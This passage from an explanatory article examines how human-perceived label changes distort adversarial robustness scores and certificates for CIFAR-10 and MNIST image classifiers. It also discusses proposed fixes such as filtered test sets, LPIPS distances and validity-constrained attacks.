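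Attacks on the earlier model would also produce invalid images, from other photographs, and a fair comparison would need human labels for those too. So far, researchers have mostly kept the unfiltered test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks the model of Bartoldson and colleagues first on CIFAR-10. Like them, it shortens the attack from 100 steps to 40, but it draws a quarter of the test images uniformly.

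### False successes on handwritten digits

The evidence for false successes comes from MNIST. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) starts from the extreme case of a classifier that assigns the same label to every image. No perturbation can change its output, so it is perfectly stable but useless. On CIFAR-10, a model that always predicted "horse" would have a robust accuracy of 10% at 8/255, 32/255 or any other budget.

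A more realistic example is a classifier that first turns every pixel black or white, depending on whether its value is below or above 0.5. Most MNIST pixels are already nearly black or nearly white. If a black pixel is raised by 0.4, the classifier still turns it black, but a person sees grey. Someone could therefore draw the missing strokes of a 4 onto a 1 in grey, and the classifier's black-and-white version of the image would stay exactly the same.

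Jacobsen and colleagues then built the attack described earlier, which uses no classifier and moves a test digit towards a similar digit of another class. A second version limits the number of changed pixels instead of the size of each change. It marks the pixels where the two digits differ by more than half the range of pixel values, groups them into regions, and tries every combination of regions. A generative network trained to produce digits then helps pick the combination that looks most like a real digit. This version changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average.

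People gave a different label to 55% of the digits in which few pixels had been changed. Tramèr and colleagues continued the work and report the L∞ rates given earlier, which range from 21% for the automated attack at a budget of 0.3 to 88% for hand edits at 0.4.

The rates of 55% and 21% are uncertain because they come from a table in the 2019 paper by Jacobsen and colleagues, whose text instead counts 48 and 14 switched digits out of 100. Both counts are seven lower in the text, perhaps because it includes only digits on which 70% of people agreed, while the table uses the most common answer. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Under the stricter 70% requirement, the rate at a budget of 0.3 may be 14%.

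Tramèr and colleagues next ran several models on the digits that had changed class under the automated attack, and compared the models' answers with people's new labels:

| Model | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | Agreement with people at 0.3 | Robust accuracy at 0.4 | Agreement with people at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| Binary-ABS, which makes pixels black or white | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |
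| Adversarially trained at 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |

The models with the best robust accuracy at 0.3 matched people's labels on none of the changed digits. There were only about 21 such digits, so the standard model's 33% is about seven correct answers. The comparison also depends on the choice of standard model. The one in the 2019 paper also scored 0% on these digits, and on the digits with few changed pixels it did slightly worse than one of the robust models (54% against 58%).

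A more controlled experiment by Tramèr and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained networks of one design at budgets from 0 to 0.4, and agreement with people on changed digits fell as the training budget rose, starting below 0.1. Robustness drops sharply beyond the training budget. A network trained at 0.3 scored 92% against attacks at 0.3 but 7% at 0.4. Insensitivity to real changes extends further, since a network trained at 0.2 agreed with people less often than a standard network did on digits changed by 0.3 or more.

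How can a model ignore changes that people see and still score well on ordinary digits? Tramèr and colleagues suggest that datasets contain features that are hard to alter and predict the label, but that people don't use. On MNIST, for instance, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8. They give a toy problem with labels of +1 and −1:

x₁ = z/2, and the oracle label is the sign of x₁

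x₂ = z with probability ½ × (1 + 1/(1 + α)), and −z otherwise

Here z is +1 or −1 at random, and α is small. A perturbation just above ½ can reverse x₁, which changes the true class. Reversing x₂ takes a perturbation of 1. A model that uses only x₂ is therefore robust to perturbations up to 0.99, and with α = 0.02 its robust accuracy is about 99%. But an attacker limited to perturbations of that size can always reverse x₁ and leave x₂ unchanged, so the model's intended accuracy is zero. Ordinary test data would not reveal this, because x₁ and x₂ nearly always agree in it.

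Randomly rotating and shifting digits during training makes some of these features less useful. Models trained this way agreed with people more often, but those trained at large budgets still did worse than a standard network.

### What a certificate guarantees

An attack can miss a model's mistakes, so researchers often regard a certificate as the stronger evidence. A certificate for a photograph x is a proof that

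f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the model provably predicts the official label throughout the ball around the image. The proof guarantees only that the prediction stays constant. Whether it is correct throughout the ball depends on what people see in the images there.

In 2019, Huan Zhang and colleagues published an MNIST model with a certified accuracy of 87% for perturbations of up to 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues tested it on all 100 digits from their automated attack at that size, including those whose class had not changed. The model gave the original label 96% of the time, consistent with its certificate. Its label matched the human label on 63% of the digits (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the 50 digits edited by hand, it matched the human label 12% of the time, about the rate expected from random guessing.

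These figures follow almost directly from the certificate. People saw a new digit in 37% of the automated examples and 88% of the hand-made ones. A model that never changed its answer would agree with people on the remaining 63% and 12%. The model behaves as Zhang and colleagues proved it would, but 87% is not the share of digits on which it is right everywhere in the ball.

Fifty digits are a small sample. If 44 of them changed class, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all test digits that someone could change by hand is about 76% to 94%. Even if the true share is only 76%, the model's intended accuracy at this budget is far below 87%.

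A certificate can make a model's mistake easier to prove. If a perturbation within the certified budget turns a horse into a dog, the certificate for the original photograph guarantees that the model still answers "horse". We then know the model is wrong without running it on the changed image, as we would have to do with an uncertified model.

### What carries over to CIFAR-10

The reasoning applies to any dataset and budget, but the MNIST rates do not apply to CIFAR-10. The MNIST budget of 0.3 equals 76.5/255, more than twice the largest CIFAR-10 budget considered here, and MNIST's black backgrounds make it easy to add a stroke.

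The crowd study by Sharif and colleagues gives a rough limit for robustness scores at 32/255. Perturbations within 25.5/255 reduced the share of answers that matched the original label to 36%. A model with 80% robust accuracy at 32/255 on the same photographs would have to keep the original label on 80% of those perturbed images, which would contradict at least 44% of people's answers. Some of those answers were guesses about ambiguous images, so not all of the 44% would be false successes, but such a score would be a reason for concern. Tramèr and colleagues warn that defences aimed at this budget may already be too insensitive to changes in the image, though they did not test any of these defences with human labels.

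At 16/255, reported scores are still too low to conflict with label changes. The larger oracle-aligned model of Addepalli and colleagues scored 26.57% under AutoAttack, and it could have reached that score entirely on photographs that never change class. Researchers who inspected images at this budget found some that were ambiguous or partly changed, so false failures are likely, but nobody has counted them.

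At 8/255, the deceptive images are evidence of false failures, but false successes have not been measured. The same is true of certificates. A model certified at 8/255 on the horse photograph that became a dog would have to label the altered image "horse". The certified CIFAR-10 accuracy of 62.84% that Zhang and Sun cite is for 2/255, where label changes should be much rarer.

A paper from July 2026 seems at first to fill the gap. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, made CIFAR-10 images that people can't recognise but that a network still labels correctly with almost complete confidence. The attack lowers the network's loss on the original label while keeping the image at least a given Euclidean distance from the original. Five people judged the images and could answer "cannot tell":

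| Minimum Euclidean distance | Smallest of the three balls that could hold it | People's accuracy | "Cannot tell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | any | 85% | 7% |
| 1 | 8/255 | 88% | 6% |
| 2.5 | 16/255 | 88% | 0% |
| 5 | 32/255 | 63% | 11% |
| 8 | none | 37% | 37% |
| 12 | none | 9% | 78% |
| 16 | none | 8% | 83% |

The striking results all occur at distances that no perturbation within 32/255 can reach. The attack has no L∞ limit, so even images at shorter distances may change some pixels by more than the matching L∞ limit allows. Each row of perturbed images has only 12 to 23 answers. At the largest distances, people mostly saw nothing they could name, so those images became ambiguous rather than changing label. The study therefore provides no rate of label change at 8/255, 16/255 or 32/255.

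An ordinary robustness score reveals little about how a model reacts to ruined images. An adversarially trained network with a robust accuracy of 45% kept the original label on every image at the largest distance, as the undefended network did. Borji reports a near-zero correlation between robust accuracy and performance on ruined images, but almost every model failed completely on the ruined images, so there was hardly any variation to correlate.

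### Which claims survive

Comparisons between models at 8/255 are mostly safe at today's scores. The leading model has 302 fewer failures in total than the earlier model, which scored 70.69%. Of the leader's failures, 727 are on invalid images and 1,902 are on images that the raters judged valid. Label changes would reverse the ranking only if the earlier model had over 1,000 failures on invalid images, which is unlikely because perturbations made against less robust models tend to be less meaningful to people. Counting failures on invalid images probably understates the leader's improvement.

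A lead of half a percentage point amounts to only 50 images, so a modest difference in the number of invalid images could produce or erase it.

Label changes also don't undermine conclusions about attacks that break a defence outright. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether AI systems can defeat published defences on their own, with budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST. One of its summary figures is the number of defences whose robust accuracy falls below half their accuracy on unperturbed images. An attacking system gets credit for any perturbed image whose true class has changed, but if this happens to only a few per cent of images, it can't push a sound defence below that threshold.

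Even at 8/255, a robustness score of 100% is the wrong target, because a model could reach it only by keeping the original label on images that people would assign to another class. The same problem arises at scores somewhat below 100%, but nobody knows exactly where it starts, because the 284 deceptive images came from one attack on one model. If the perturbations really changed the class of all 284, a model that always agreed with people would score at most 97.2%. Any further label changes that AutoAttack did not find would lower this limit.

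High scores at 32/255 are not good evidence of robustness unless people have checked that the images on which the model kept its answer still show the original class. The claim that MNIST is nearly solved is also unsupported, because it relied on models with high scores at perturbation budgets where people often see a different digit.

### Filtering the test set

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing photographs that AutoAttack can make invalid. Their remaining 9,273 photographs would favour their own model if everyone used them as a fixed test set. One could instead choose the photographs before attacking any model. Addepalli and colleagues evaluate models separately on images with different levels of contrast, because low-contrast images are the easiest to change. A high-contrast test set would not favour any one model, but it would leave out many photographs that people can easily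 recognise, and a model might score well only because the selected photographs are easier.

Another option is to keep every photograph and have people judge each new model's failures. Collecting five labels for each of 2,629 images, or about 13,000 labels, would cost about $100 in payments to participants at the rate Peterson and colleagues paid for CIFAR-10H. Adding 1,000 images on which the model's answer did not change would cost less than $40 more, and the correction would no longer be one-sided, at least for the images that the attack produced.

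The raters and the rule would have to be independent of the model's developers, because scores will gradually rise if developers can decide which successful attacks to excuse. Fort argues that benchmarks should test whether a perturbation has altered the features people use, instead of treating every changed prediction as a failure. That is reasonable, but he made the argument while defending his own method against an attack, using two images he had picked.

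### Changing the distance or the attack

Laidlaw and colleagues replace the L∞ ball with one based on LPIPS, the distance that Addepalli and colleagues use in training:

d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

Here φ(x) collects a neural network's internal responses to x, scaled so that every layer contributes comparably. Across seven kinds of attack, this distance correlated strongly (r = 0.94) with how often people noticed a difference. They also trained CIFAR-10 models against perturbations limited by it:

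| Training | Unperturbed | L∞ attack at 8/255 | All four of L∞, Euclidean, warping and recolouring attacks | Strongest LPIPS attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 86.8% | 49.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 52.5% | 4.6% | 0.0% |
| LPIPS, measured by the model itself | 82.4% | 30.2% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
| LPIPS, measured by AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

Models trained with LPIPS score about 20 points lower on the usual benchmark but are much more robust to a mixture of attacks, so a new distance would change how models rank. It is unclear whether the new ranking would be fairer, because the human study measured whether people notice changes to larger photographs, and nobody asked people what the CIFAR-10 images at the chosen limit show. Images that fool a model under the new limit could also have changed class.

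Addepalli and colleagues found that LPIPS based on AlexNet, an early image network, could not separate perturbations that preserve the class from those that change it, while an adversarially trained network separated them well. They sorted the perturbations by the kind of attack that made them, without human labels, so the result is stronger evidence against AlexNet than for the robust network. No simple distance can match people's judgement perfectly, so any replacement for the L∞ ball needs its own human check.

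Bartoldson and colleagues also call for attacks that must keep the image valid. In symbols, the attack would solve

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε with V(x + δ, y) = 1 of L(θ, x + δ, y)

where V is a judge that returns 1 if y is still a fair label. If the judge is too lenient, false failures remain. If it is too strict, it blocks legitimate attacks and makes weak models look robust, which is the problem AutoAttack was meant to solve.

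Addepalli and colleagues use gradient-free attacks at 16/255, which avoids the need for an explicit judge. At that budget, a standard adversarially trained model scored 15.77% under their gradient attack and 26.47% under Square Attack, which is gradient-free. Some of the 10.7-point difference may come from false failures that Square Attack avoids, and some probably comes from real weaknesses that it is too weak to find. Only human labels for both sets of images could separate the two.

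A second network is a poor check on whether a perturbed image still shows its original class, because it can accept many images that people cannot recognise. In Borji's experiment, a network of another design still recognised the original class in 48.5% of the images at a distance of 16, while people recognised it in 8%. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, was closer to people at that distance, with 24%, but at a distance of 8 it recognised 66%, compared with 37% for people.

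None of these repairs tests for false successes. That requires perturbed images whose new class people have already agreed on, so that one can check how each model classifies them. Jacobsen and colleagues argue that evaluations should measure this kind of insensitivity alongside accuracy and ordinary robustness, and Tramèr and colleagues suggest using a robust model's gradients to make such images for datasets harder than MNIST. The 284 deceptive images from the relabelling study would be a natural start for CIFAR-10, but they could not test the model they came from because, by definition, that model agrees with most of the raters on every one.
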